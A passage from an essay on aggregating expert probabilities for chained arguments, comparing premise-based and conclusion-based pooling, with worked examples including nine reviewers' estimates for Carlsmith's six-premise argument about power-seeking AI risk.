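Premise-based pooling can lose agreement on the conclusion even when no one is certain. When Ann and Ben swapped their answers to the second premise, both put the conclusion at 16%, but premise-based pooling still gave 25%. We will call the people with the swapped answers Clara (20% and 80%) and Dan (80% and 20%).

Longer arguments can make the gap much larger. If six people assess six premises, and each gives 10% to a different premise and 95% to the other five, they all put the conclusion at 7.7%. But the average for each premise is 81%, and multiplying the six averages gives 28%.

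A defender of premise-based pooling can reply that agreement of this kind should count for little. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls unanimity spurious when people agree on a judgement but not on their reasons for it. He is criticizing the Pareto principle in economics, under which society should prefer one option to another whenever all its members do.

In Mongin's example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a rich neighbour. One group expects the bridge to bring in so many foreign goods and people that the old way of life will disappear, and welcomes this. The other group values the old way of life, but expects the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. Mongin argues that an outside organisation shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to build, because it can draw its reasons only from theirs, which conflict. Dietrich and List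 apply the same idea to probabilities, noting that people may agree about a compound claim without agreeing on its basis.

For Clara and Dan, this argument weakens the case for 16% but doesn't support 25%. Mongin says that spurious unanimity doesn't commit the observer to the opposite view. To choose between the two figures, we have to ask what Clara and Dan might each be right about.

| Who is right about premise 1 | Who is right about premise 2 | Probability of the conclusion |
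|---|---|---|
| Clara | Clara | 16% |
| Dan | Dan | 16% |
| Clara | Dan | 4% |
| Dan | Clara | 64% |

If one of them is right about both premises, the answer is 16% whichever one it is, so their different reasons don't matter. Premise-based pooling gives the average of all four rows, which is 25%. That is correct if the four cases are equally likely, so that knowing who is right about one premise doesn't help us predict who is right about the other. The bridge example also depends on mixed cases. If the first group is right about what the bridge will do and the second is right about what is worth keeping, building the bridge is a mistake.

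The charge of spurious unanimity is therefore reasonable when the premises call for different kinds of knowledge. An engineer may know more about how hard safe systems are to build, and an economist more about the incentives to deploy them. But an equal average isn't the best response in that case either. If Clara is the expert on premise 1 and Dan on premise 2, the group should use the third row and report 4%.

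Mongin has another example in which treating an agreed probability as binding gives a badly wrong answer. Two people each draw a ball from an urn, see only their own, and put it back. Say that one ball in ten is white. An observer asks each person how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who has drawn a white ball answers 10%, because the other ball would have to be white too. If both answer 10%, the observer can infer that both drew white, so the number is certainly even. Linear pooling of the two answers gives 10%, which Mongin takes as a reason to question that rule.

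Pooling the premises gets closer to the truth in this case, but not close enough. Each person is certain that their own ball is white and gives the other ball a 10% chance, so the average for each ball is 55%. Multiplying gives a 30% chance that both are white and a 20% chance that neither is, so the chance that the number is even is about 50%. The observer gets the right answer by trusting each person completely about their own ball. Dietrich and List's theorem rules out that solution because the theorem requires each member to have the same weight on every premise.

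The urn example works only because the two people don't talk. Mongin points out that if they hear each other's answers, each can infer that the other drew white, and both revise their answers to certainty. So an agreed figure for the conclusion is harder to dismiss after a panel has discussed the premises and shared what its members know.

The possibility of spurious agreement also complicates the case for averaging. Dietrich and List mention it as a reason to preserve consensus only on premises, but their linearity theorem needs the global requirement when the premises are logically independent. A group that accepts Mongin's argument therefore can't use the theorem to justify averaging the premises. If the group rejects the argument, it can use the theorem, but it must then preserve unanimous certainty about the conclusion, so it can't simply multiply the averaged premise probabilities.

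### When everyone agrees that the premises are unrelated

Conclusion-based pooling can also lose a point of agreement. Ann and Ben both think the two premises are independent, but the premises are dependent in their linear pool. The pooled probability of the second premise is 50%, but it rises to 68% if the first is true (34% for both premises, divided by 50% for the first). It rises because Ben gave the first premise four times the probability that Ann did, so learning that it is true shifts weight towards his estimates. If they started with equal weight, Ben's rises to 80% and Ann's falls to 20%, which makes the pooled probability of the second premise 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%.

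Laddaga raised the problem that pooling can lose independence in 1977, and Lehrer and Wagner replied in *Probability amalgamation and the independence issue* (1983). *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) reports that both sides accept that two events that are independent for every member will usually not be independent in the linear pool. With two members who both have some weight, independence survives only if they agree on the probability of at least one of the events.

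The effect is sometimes tiny. In an example from Pennock and Wellman's *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013), one person gives two independent events 50% each and another gives them 80% and 60%. Their average probabilities for the two events are 65% and 55%, which multiply to 35.75%, while their average probability that both happen is 36.5%.

A different formula can preserve the agreement between Ann and Ben. The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the members' probabilities for each complete combination of true and false, then scales the results to add up to 100%. For Ann and Ben, all four geometric means are 16%, so each combination ends up with 25%. The premises remain independent, and the probability of the conclusion is the same whether the group reads it from the pool or multiplies the pooled premises. (Applying the geometric mean of odds to the conclusion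 alone gave 21%, because that calculation treats the other three combinations as a single event.)

Pennock and Wellman show that the logarithmic pool can fail to preserve complete agreement about two events when a third event depends on them. Suppose two people agree that the first two events are independent and that each has a probability of 50%. They also agree about the third event, except when the first two both happen, where one gives it 10% and the other 90%. The logarithmic pool lowers the probability of each of the first two events to 44% and the probability that both happen from 25% to 17%, which makes them dependent. The pool takes probability away from the combinations where the two people disagree about what happens next, which is an alarming property for a chain of risk estimates.

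Genest and Wagner (1987), in *Further evidence against independence preservation in expert judgement synthesis*, proved that the problem is general. Their result covers any rule in which the group's probability for each complete combination depends, apart from the final scaling, only on the members' probabilities for that combination. When there are at least five combinations, such a rule can preserve every agreed independence only if it makes one member a dictator. The logarithmic pool could succeed for Ann and Ben because two premises make only four combinations. Three premises make eight, and six make 64.

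Dietrich and List note that if the agenda includes every combination of events and the group judges each event separately, preserving all agreed independence again requires a dictator. Wagner (2009), in *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation*, similarly concludes that when people's opinions deserve equal weight, with a few exceptions, no averaging rule preserves independence in every case.

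Some people take these theorems as a reason to give up on preserving independence, while others think that experts' agreement about independence is too valuable to lose. Knowing which factors are unrelated is often central to understanding a subject, and experts may be right about this even when they disagree about the probabilities. Jehle and Fitelson (2009) consider a constraint that preserves agreed conditional independence, among others, for the equal weight view, which says that equally qualified people should give each other's opinions the same weight.

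Wheeler (2019), in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, defends a similar principle for evidence that everyone considers irrelevant. Ann and Ben's linear pool violates this principle, and might lead a funder to pay for research into the first premise to learn about the second, although both advisers say this would be pointless. Wheeler proposes imprecise probabilities, which let the group hold a set of probabilities instead of one. Ann and Ben could then keep both their views, which put the conclusion at 4% and 64%, but the funder would still have to choose a single number for any calculation that needs one.

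Requiring a pooling method to preserve every independence the members agree on is too strong. With several premises, members may agree by coincidence that some complicated combination of them is independent of another, and Pennock and Wellman see little value in preserving such agreements. Wagner suggests looking for a method that suits the opinions being pooled and preserves the independence that matters. If the only aim is to keep the premises independent, averaging the members' probabilities for each premise and multiplying the averages does this. Genest and Wagner's theorem doesn't rule this method out because the probability it gives each combination of premises also depends on the members' probabilities for other combinations.

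Whether the group should keep even that much depends on why its members disagree. Suppose the two premises are that a bent coin will land heads on its first toss and on its second. Ann thinks this coin lands heads 20% of the time and Ben thinks 80%, and both say that one toss doesn't affect the other. An onlooker who trusts them equally should put the probability of two heads at 34%, and the probability of a second head after seeing the first at 68%. Now suppose the premises are about two different coins, and being right about one is no sign of being right about the other. Ann and Ben could give the same answers as before, but the onlooker should now put the probability of two heads at 25%.

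## How correlated answers make the two results differ

The nine-point gap between Ann and Ben's two group figures equals the covariance between their answers to the two premises. With linear pooling, this equality holds for any group and any answers.

### Two premises

Let p and q be a member's probabilities for the first and second premise, and let mean( ) be the plain average over the members. Then

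mean(pq) = mean(p) × mean(q) + cov(p, q).

The left side is conclusion-based pooling of the members' own products, and the first term on the right is premise-based pooling. Each member's answer on each premise differs from the group average by some amount, positive or negative. The covariance is the product of a member's two differences, averaged over all members.

The proof takes a few lines. Write a member's answers as p = mean(p) + a and q = mean(q) + b, so that a and b are the member's distances from the averages. The member's own product is then

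mean(p) × mean(q) + mean(p) × b + mean(q) × a + ab.

When we average this over the members, the distances above each average cancel those below it, so a and b both average zero and the two middle terms vanish. That leaves the product of the averages plus the average of ab, which is the covariance.

Ann's estimates for both premises are 30 points below the average, and Ben's are 30 points above it. Multiplying each person's two differences gives (−0.3) × (−0.3) = 0.09 for Ann and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for Ben. The same calculation works for the other small groups, including the three judges if a yes counts as 100% and a no as 0%.

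| Group | Premise-based | Covariance | Average own product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | 25% | +9 points | 34% |
| Clara and Dan | 25% | −9 points | 16% |
| The three judges | 44% | −11 points | 33% |

The covariance is zero if all the members agree about either premise. It can't be larger than the product of the two standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers to each premise are spread. The gap is therefore large only if members disagree widely about both premises and the same people give the higher answers to both.

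A synthetic estimate is the product of one probability for each premise, each drawn from a randomly chosen respondent. Ann and Ben's answers allow four of these: 4%, 16%, 16% and 64%. Their average is 25%, the premise-based figure. The average of the synthetic estimates always equals the premise-based figure, because drawing each answer separately removes any tendency for high answers to come from the same person.

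Anyone who simulates a risk model with several experts has to make this choice, perhaps without noticing. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach of SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Its models multiply the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds and the damage done. Each run of the simulation picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's answers. SaferAI does this because the experts' estimates are correlated. Over many runs, the average result is the average of the experts' own results, so this is conclusion-based pooling. Picking a new expert for each factor would be premise-based pooling.

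### Longer chains

For a longer argument, we can apply the identity one premise at a time, treating the product so far as p and the next premise as q. With three premises, and with c as the distance from the average on the third premise r, the full expression is

mean(pqr) = mean(p) × mean(q) × mean(r) + mean(r) × cov(p, q) + mean(q) × cov(p, r) + mean(p) × cov(q, r) + mean(abc).

With three premises, the exact formula has one term for each pair and one for all three together. Six premises give 15 terms for pairs and 42 for larger combinations, so the formula no longer helps much in understanding why the two results differ.

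A simpler formula is available if the answers are roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Suppose the logarithms of a group's answers to one premise have mean μ and variance σ². The average answer is then exp(μ + σ²/2). Taking logarithms turns each person's product into a sum, and the variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the sum of the pairwise covariances. If the logarithms are jointly normal, the average own product is therefore

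exp(sum of the μ's + half the sum of the σ²'s + sum of the pairwise covariances).

The first two parts also appear when we multiply the average answers, so they cancel, and

average own product ÷ product of the averages = exp(sum of the pairwise covariances of the logarithms).

If the logarithms of the answers to six premises each have a standard deviation of 0.5, and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, then the covariance of each pair is the correlation times the two standard deviations, or 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The covariances of the 15 pairs add up to 1.875, so the two results differ by a factor of exp(1.875), or about 6.5. Two analysts with the same answers could therefore report 1% and 6.5%.

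The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of premises. With the same spread and correlation, three premises give a factor of 1.5, while ten premises have 45 pairs and give a factor of more than 250. Halving the correlation to 0.25 lowers the factor for six premises from 6.5 to 2.6.

These factors are only a rough guide, because a lognormal distribution has no upper limit and probabilities can't exceed 100%. A standard deviation of 0.5 puts about two-thirds of the group within a factor of 1.65 of the median. If the median is 50%, that range is 30% to 82%, which seems reasonable, but the distribution also gives 8% of the group a probability above 100%. If the median is 80%, it does so for a third of the group.

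The gap is also limited because no probability can exceed 100%. The product of one person's answers therefore can't be higher than their lowest answer, and the average of these products can't be higher than the lowest premise average. If six premises each average 80%, premise-based pooling gives 26%, and conclusion-based pooling gives at most 80%, or about 3.1 times as much, however strongly the answers are correlated.

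The formula fits better when some of the factors are quantities with no upper limit. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would help criminals carry out ransomware attacks on small companies. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues suggest that this could be entirely because probabilities can't exceed 1. In models that include unbounded quantities, the two ways of pooling could easily differ more than they do for a chain of probabilities.

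### Nine reviewers of Carlsmith's argument

Open Philanthropy invited people to review Carlsmith's report and published probabilities from twelve of them. Nine gave a figure for all six premises. These nine are mostly philosophers and AI researchers, plus an anonymous software engineer. The table lists them by the product of each reviewer's six probabilities, from highest to lowest.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Own product |
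|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 43.5% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30.0% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11.4% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
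| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Mean | 62% | 67% | 52% | 58% | 53% | 84% | 11.2% |
| Median | 65% | 80% | 65% | 63% | 50% | 90% | 3.5% |

The nine invited reviewers are a small, non-random sample, so their answers help show how the pooling methods behave but are no guide to how large the risk is. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked them for "rough subjective probabilities" and acknowledged that some of the claims were imprecisely defined.

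Leaving out the other three reviewers removes the highest overall figure, which was above 77% and came from Nate Soares, who merged several premises into one. The other two left out are an anonymous computer scientist, who skipped premise 3 and put the overall risk below 0.001%, and David Wallace, who gave no figure for premise 6 and put the risk at 2%. The remaining nine also gave overall figures, but some of these differ from the products of their premise figures, and the calculations below use only the products.

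| Pooling formula | Premise-based | Pooled own products |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5.6% | 11.2% |
| Median | 9.6% | 3.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.6% | 1.35% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The highest of these figures is more than nine times the lowest, although all of them come from the same 54 answers. Conclusion-based pooling gives a higher figure than premise-based pooling with the arithmetic mean, but a lower one with the median and the geometric mean of odds. So a critic who suspects a group of choosing its method to make the risk look large or small would have to check both the formula and whether the group pooled premises or conclusions.

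### Why the mean of the products is higher

The reviewers' answers covary positively for 12 of the 15 pairs of premises. The strongest correlation, 0.91, is between premise 3, the difficulty of building safe systems, and premise 5, the growth of power-seeking until humanity has lost control. Reviewers who expect the technical problem to be hard also expect the world to fail to contain the damage, either because they have seen something the others missed or because they are generally pessimistic.

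Answers to a few pairs of premises are negatively correlated, including the first two. Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel doubt that APS systems will be possible by 2070 but think the incentives to build them would be strong. Thorstad and the anonymous engineer are confident about the first premise and much less so about the second. As a result, after two premises the average running product is slightly below the product of the averages.

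| After premise | Product of the averages | Average running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.9% | 61.9% |
| 2 | 41.6% | 39.7% |
| 3 | 21.7% | 24.4% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 11.9% |
| 6 | 5.6% | 11.2% |

The largest proportional change is at premise 5, where the average running product goes from 1.3 to 1.8 times the product of the averages. The average running product after four premises is 16.2%, and the average answer to premise 5 is 53%. Multiplying these gives 8.6%, but the average running product after premise 5 is 11.9%. The 3.3-point difference is the covariance between the forecasters' running products and their answers to premise 5. It arises because Kokotajlo and Lifland, who have by far the highest running products, also give premise 5 high probabilities (95% and 80%).

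Over the whole chain, the two results differ by 5.6 points. The 15 pairwise covariances account for 4.8 of those points, and the terms for larger combinations of premises account for the other 0.8. The covariance between premises 3 and 5 contributes nearly a third of the 4.8 points.

The 11.2% mean depends heavily on two reviewers, Kokotajlo and Lifland, whose products make up 73% of the sum of all nine. Without Kokotajlo, the mean would be 7.1%. For six of the nine reviewers, the product of their own answers is below 10%. An arithmetic mean should give high estimates this much influence if there is a real chance that one of the pessimists is right, but the pooled figure then mostly reflects how high the pessimists' estimates are.

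### Why medians can reverse the order

Pooling by the median has no equivalent of the covariance identity. In some cases, the covariance is as large as it can be and yet the two median results are equal. Suppose an odd number of people stand in the same order on every premise, from the most optimistic to the most pessimistic. The same person is then in the middle each time, so multiplying the medians gives that person's own product, which is also the median of everyone's individual products. For the same reason, such a group never faces the discursive dilemma when it votes.

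When answers are pooled by taking medians, the two results differ when different people are in the middle on different premises. The three judges are an extreme case because their answers are all 0% or 100%. Taking the median of such answers is the same as majority voting, so it produces the same contradiction as before.

Multiplying the nine reviewers' median answers for each premise gives 9.6%, but only three reviewers get a product that high from their own answers. The others usually have at least one answer well below the median, which is enough to make their product low. The anonymous engineer, for example, is well above the median on premises 1, 3 and 5 but gives premise 4 only 10%, against a median of 63%. That answer makes the engineer's product about six times smaller than the median answer would. No answer to premise 4 could raise a product by a similar factor, because even 100%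 is only 1.6 times the median. Low answers can lower a product much more than high answers can raise it, and the premise medians don't reflect how low the low answers are.

Conclusion-based pooling can also give the higher result. Suppose three people give two premises 90% and 50%, 50% and 90%, and 50% and 50%. The median for each premise is 50%, so premise-based pooling gives 25%. The three people's own products are 45%, 45% and 25%, so conclusion-based pooling gives 45%. This happens because each premise has one unusually high answer, from a different person. In a long chain where most answers are close to 100%, the answers are more likely to resemble the reviewers', with scattered low ones. If the logarithms of the answers followed a joint normal distribution, the two results would agree in a large group, because that distribution is symmetric.

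Other summaries of people's beliefs have the same problem. When experts give a single best guess, they tend to report the mode, the value they think most likely. Murray and colleagues, in their study of ransomware, call it "statistically unsound" to pool these modes directly across experts and factors, because the result doesn't correspond to any relevant feature of the distribution of total risk. They instead fit a distribution to each expert's best guess and range, and sample from it. A product of medians is easy to calculate but has much the same weakness, because it generally isn't the median of anything the group believes about the conclusion.

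### Why one geometric mean agrees with itself and the other doesn't

The geometric mean of probabilities gives 1.2% at either level because it consists entirely of multiplying and taking a root. For n people and two premises,

(p₁q₁ × … × pₙqₙ)^(1/n) = (p₁ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) × (q₁ × … × qₙ)^(1/n).

The left side of the equation pools the products, and the right side multiplies the pooled premises. The two sides are equal however the answers covary and however many premises there are. A group that wants its premises to multiply to its conclusion, and its conclusion to be a pool of its members' conclusions, might think this equation shows it can have both.

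This formula doesn't treat an event and its opposite alike. *Aggregating forecasts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of two forecasters who put the chance of rain at 80% and 99%. The geometric mean is 89%. Their chances of no rain are 20% and 1%, with a geometric mean of 4.5%. The group's probabilities are incoherent because the two means add up to 93.5% rather than 100%. Reporting only the chance of rain hides the problem, but the answer then depends on whether the question was about rain or dry weather.

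Scaling both figures up so that they add to 100% turns the 89% into 95.2%, which is the geometric mean of odds. Pooling by the geometric mean of odds therefore means taking the geometric mean of probabilities and then correcting it with this scaling, and the correction depends on where we apply it.

The correction is small when applied to the reviewers' own products. The geometric mean is 1.195% for "all six premises hold" and 87.4% for "at least one fails". These add up to 88.6%, so scaling them to total 100% multiplies the 1.195% by 1.13, giving 1.35%. When the correction is applied to the premises, it happens six times. It multiplies the pooled figure by only 1.10 for premise 6, but by 1.48 for premise 3 and 1.54 for premise 5, because the reviewers disagree so much on those two. Together, the six corrections multiply the 1.195% by 3.9, giving 4.6%.

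With the geometric mean of odds, premise-based pooling never gives the lower figure for a chain like this, whatever the covariance. Clara and Dan's covariance is negative and Ann and Ben's is positive, but premise-based pooling gives 25% for both pairs. Pooling their conclusions gives 16% for Clara and Dan and 21% for Ann and Ben. The chain fails if at least one premise is false, which covers many combinations of true and false premises. The geometric mean of a total is always at least as large as the total of the geometric means of its parts. Pooling only the conclusion treats failure as a single event and gives it the larger figure. Pooling the premises separately and multiplying has the same effect as pooling every combination separately, which gives failure less weight and so raises the probability of catastrophe.

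Other methods fall between premise-based and conclusion-based pooling. A chain of six steps has seven possible outcomes, since it can break at any step or run to the end. If we take the geometric mean of the reviewers' probabilities for each outcome and scale the seven results to add up to 100%, the probability that all six steps happen is 1.75%. Pettigrew and Weisberg make the general point in *Geometric Pooling* that a geometric pool is defined only over a specified partition, a list of possibilities exactly one of which is true.

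| What the group pools geometrically | Probability of the conclusion |
|---|---|
| The conclusion, as a single yes-or-no event | 1.35% |
| The seven ways the chain can end | 1.75% |
| Each premise, followed by multiplication | 4.6% |

Anyone who recommends the geometric mean of odds for estimates like these should therefore say what to apply it to. Linear pooling doesn't have this problem, because the average probability that all six steps happen is 11.2% whether the group pools two outcomes or seven. The gap appears only when the group multiplies the premise averages.

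### What one extreme reviewer does

Thorstad's product is about one in five million, some 18,000 times smaller than the next lowest. He gives premise 3 a probability of 0.1% and premise 5 a probability of 0.5%, although his estimates for premises 1 and 6 are above average. The table shows the results without his estimates.

| Pooling formula | Premise-based, all nine | Premise-based, without Thorstad | Own products, all nine | Own products, without Thorstad |
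|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5.6% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 12.6% |
| Median | 9.6% | 10.9% | 3.5% | 6.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.6% | 10.1% | 1.35% | 5.2% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 1.2% | 4.7% | 1.2% | 4.7% |

Leaving out Thorstad changes the arithmetic mean of the individual products least. His product is so close to zero that it adds almost nothing to the total, so the main change is dividing by eight instead of nine. The premise-based mean rises by 39%, because his low answers pull down the averages for premises 2, 3, 4 and 5, and multiplying compounds the four reductions. Several of his answers are low together, which adds to the covariance, so without him the ratio of the first mean to the second falls from 2.0 to 1.6.

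Leaving him out nearly doubles the median of the reviewers' own products because the sample is very small and has a wide gap in the middle. With eight reviewers, the median is 6.3%, the midpoint between Tarsney's 3.5% and Nanda's 9.0%. It matters little how extreme he is, since leaving out Garfinkel or Aschenbrenner instead would give the same median.

The geometric means change most, and they depend on the exact size of Thorstad's tiny answers. If he had given premise 3 a probability of 1% instead of 0.1%, the geometric mean of odds for the own products would have been 1.7% instead of 1.35%, while the arithmetic mean would still have been 11.2%. A questionnaire asking for rough probabilities probably cannot distinguish 0.1% from 1%. That is a reason not to use a geometric rule on these answers without first asking him how firmly he meant the figure.

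Thorstad's very low answers also make the lognormal formula fail badly. The pairwise covariances of the nine reviewers' logarithms add up to 4.9, so the formula predicts that the mean of the products will be about 135 times the product of the means. The true factor is 2.0, and the ceiling for these answers is 9.4. Thorstad's answers dominate the covariances because going from 1% to 0.1% is as big a step on a logarithmic scale as going from 100% to 10%, but they barely affect the arithmetic means that the formula is supposed to compare. For the other eight reviewers, the formula works fairly well, predicting a factor of 2.0 when the true one is 1.6. Their logarithms have an average correlation of about 0.25, half the value in the example that gave a factor of 6.5.

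## Pooling probabilities that are conditional on earlier steps

A group that uses linear pooling can make the two procedures agree exactly by changing each member's weight from one step to the next, without changing anyone's answers. Premise-based pooling normally weights members equally at every step. When the premises are conditional on earlier steps, this is a mistake by the standards of linear pooling, because the equally weighted averages aren't the conditional probabilities implied by the group's average view.

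### Aida and Bjorn

For *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates surveyed 42 people about a version of Carlsmith's argument and built thousands of synthetic estimates from their answers. An online commenter on the essay doubted that each person's answers were unrelated across the steps, and invented two forecasters to show how much this matters. Aida gives each of six steps a probability of 10%, and Bjorn gives each 99%.

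Aida's stage probabilities multiply to one in a million and Bjorn's to 94%, so conclusion-based pooling gives 47%. Premise-based pooling averages their probabilities at each stage, which gives 54.5%, and then multiplies the six averages to get 2.6%.

Suppose 1,000 possible futures match Aida's probabilities and another 1,000 match Bjorn's. The first stage happens in 100 of Aida's futures and 990 of Bjorn's, which is 1,090 out of 2,000, or 54.5%. Only those 1,090 futures count toward the probability of the second stage given the first. The second stage happens in 10 of Aida's 100 and about 980 of Bjorn's 990, so that probability is 990 out of 1,090, or 90.8%. The equal average is 54.5% because it gives Aida's 100 remaining futures the same total weight as Bjorn's 990.

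The same calculation for all six stages brings the group back to 47%.

| Stage | Aida's weight | Pooled probability of the stage | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| 2 | 9.2% | 90.8% | 49.5% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 98.1% | 48.6% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 98.9% | 48.0% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 99.0% | 47.6% |
| 6 | 0.001% | 99.0% | 47.1% |

Aida still has a large effect on the result, because her doubt about the first stage lowers the group's probability for that stage from 99% to 54.5%, and the conclusion can't be more probable than that. Giving both people equal weight at every stage amounts to tossing a new coin each time to decide whom to believe. Bjorn would win all six tosses only one time in 64, which is why the result is so low even though the group started with even odds that he was right.

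The commenter's 0.4% is the geometric mean of odds of the two final figures, so it comes from conclusion-based pooling, and the drop from 47% is due entirely to the formula. The commenter attributed the lower figure to taking the geometric mean or splitting the argument into stages. Applying the same formula to each stage instead gives 76.8% per stage, which multiplies to 20.6% over six stages. The drop from 47% to 2.6% is due to the weights.

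### The weighting formula

Suppose all members have equal weight at the start. Member i gives the first step a probability of pᵢ, and gives the second a probability of qᵢ if the first happens. In the linear pool, the first step has a probability of mean(p), and both steps together have a probability of mean(pq). Dividing the second by the first gives the pool's conditional probability:

P(second given first) = mean(pq) / mean(p) = (p₁q₁ + … + pₙqₙ) / (p₁ + … + pₙ).

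This is a weighted average of the members' answers to the second step, where member i's weight is

pᵢ / (p₁ + … + pₙ).

Each member's weight is proportional to the probability they gave the first step. At later steps, it is proportional to their running product for all the earlier steps. (If the members started with unequal weights, we multiply each running product by the starting weight.)

With these weights, the pooled probability of each step is the average running product after that step divided by the average running product before it. If r is the answer to a third step, the pooled probabilities multiply to

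mean(p) × [mean(pq) / mean(p)] × [mean(pqr) / mean(pq)] = mean(pqr).

With any number of steps, each average cancels against the next, leaving only the last one, which is the average of the members' own products. The 68% for Ann and Ben's second premise came from these weights, and 50% × 68% is 34%, the same result as conclusion-based pooling.

The weighted average for the second step exceeds the equal-weight average by cov(p, q) / mean(p). For Ann and Ben, the difference is 0.09 / 0.5 = 0.18, or 18 percentage points. If the covariance is zero, the two averages are equal.

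For Carlsmith's nine reviewers, the change is largest at premise 5.

| Premise | Equal weights | Weights from the earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.9% | 61.9% |
| 2 | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| 3 | 52.2% | 61.6% |
| 4 | 57.6% | 66.1% |
| 5 | 53.3% | 73.7% |
| 6 | 83.8% | 94.0% |
| Product | 5.6% | 11.2% |

Kokotajlo and Lifland together have 59% of the weight by premise 5, compared with 22% if all nine reviewers had equal weight. Thorstad, who gave premise 3 a probability of 0.1%, has about 0.003% of the weight. The pooled figure falls slightly at premise 2 because the reviewers' answers to the first two premises are negatively correlated.

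Wording the conditional questions carefully can't prevent the mistake, because the group still has to judge whose worldview would look most credible if the earlier steps had happened.

Bates acknowledged a related weakness in drawing each step's probability from a random respondent. If the probabilities of two steps are correlated, the draw for the later step has to depend on the result of the earlier one. In Bates's example, the best route to advanced AI might turn out to be copying a human brain in software, which might also make it easier to give AI human values. Bates tried to fix the method and concluded that the problem didn't invalidate it, but that solving the problem would take a better statistician.

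Following the weighting formula, we can correct the average by drawing the respondent for each step with a probability proportional to the product of that person's probabilities for the earlier steps. The synthetic estimates then have the same average as the respondents' own products. This doesn't make the two distributions match, and Bates was mainly interested in the distribution.

### Specialists who know one step

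These weights can seem unfair because they reduce an expert's influence over premise 5 if the expert gave premise 1 a low probability. A security expert, for example, might doubt that anyone will build advanced AI by 2070 but know more than the rest of the panel about whether people could contain it.

The formula makes sense if each starting weight is the chance that a member's whole view is right. When a step happens, views that gave it a low probability become less credible, and so do their later predictions. This fits Aida and Bjorn, whose answers seem to come from two general outlooks. It fits the security expert badly if the expert's doubt about premise 1 is an amateur's guess and the answer to premise 5 rests on years of work.

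To test the formula on specialists, suppose six people each know the correct probability of a different step and answer 50% for the other five because they have no idea. The correct probability of every step is 90% in one version and 10% in the other.

| | Every step is 90% likely | Every step is 10% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Correct probability of the conclusion | 53% | 0.0001% |
| Premise-based pooling, equal weights | 3.3% | 0.7% |
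| Conclusion-based pooling | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| Step 6 specialist's weight at step 6, by the formula | 10% | 50% |

In the first version, the objection is correct about the weights. The only person who knows anything about step 6 has 10% of the weight there, less than the equal share of 17%. The other five gained weight because each gave a high probability to the step they knew, but those probabilities are not evidence of how much they know about step 6.

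In the second version, the step 6 specialist has half the weight because each of the others gave a low probability to one of the earlier steps. This helps, but only by luck, because the weights depend on how high each person's earlier answers were, and you can't tell from those answers how much a specialist knows about the current step.

When every step is 90% likely, equal weights give 3.3%, only slightly closer to 53% than 2.8% is. When every step is 10% likely, they do worse than conclusion-based pooling. The group gets the right answer in both versions only if it lets each specialist decide the probability of the step they know.

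The argument from specialised expertise is a good reason to pool premises only if the weights match each person's expertise on each premise. Leitgeb notes in *Imaging all the People* that the weights in a linear pool might reflect members' expertise or how much the group respects them. But an ordinary linear pool gives each person one weight, which applies to every claim. A group that trusts an engineer on premise 3 and an economist on premise 2 needs a separate set of weights for each premise, and must then multiply the pooled probabilities.

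A panel could get much of the benefit by telling its members to leave a premise blank if they know nothing about it. In the example, each premise would then have only one answer, the correct one, so the product would also be correct. Conclusion-based pooling would be impossible, since nobody would have a complete set of answers to multiply. The 50% answers cause the error in the example because the group averages them as if they were judgements.

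This remedy requires the panel to know who the specialists are. They are fairly easy to identify for a question about chip production, but much harder for premise 5, since nobody has a record of predicting whether humans will permanently lose control to AI. If the panel can't identify a specialist, it has to decide how far success on one premise should raise its trust in a person's other answers. Equal weights are reasonable if that trust doesn't carry over, and the formula is right if it carries over completely. The commenter who invented Aida and Bjorn favoured something between the two.

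### When the first premise comes true

The choice of weights matters in practice when one of the steps happens. Suppose a group decided in 2026 that Carlsmith's first premise, that building APS systems would become possible and affordable by 2070, had already come true. The definition of these systems has no sharp threshold, so a strict reader could disagree, but the calculation below assumes the premise is true.

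The nine reviewers' answers then give three different group figures.

| Method | Before | After premise 1 comes true |
|---|---|---|
| Premise-based pooling | 5.6% | 9.0% |
| Conclusion-based, keeping equal weights | 11.2% | 16.0% |
| Conclusion-based, revising the weights | 11.2% | 18.1% |

With premise-based pooling, the group drops premise 1 and multiplies the averages for the other five. Each member's influence stays the same, regardless of how well they predicted premise 1.

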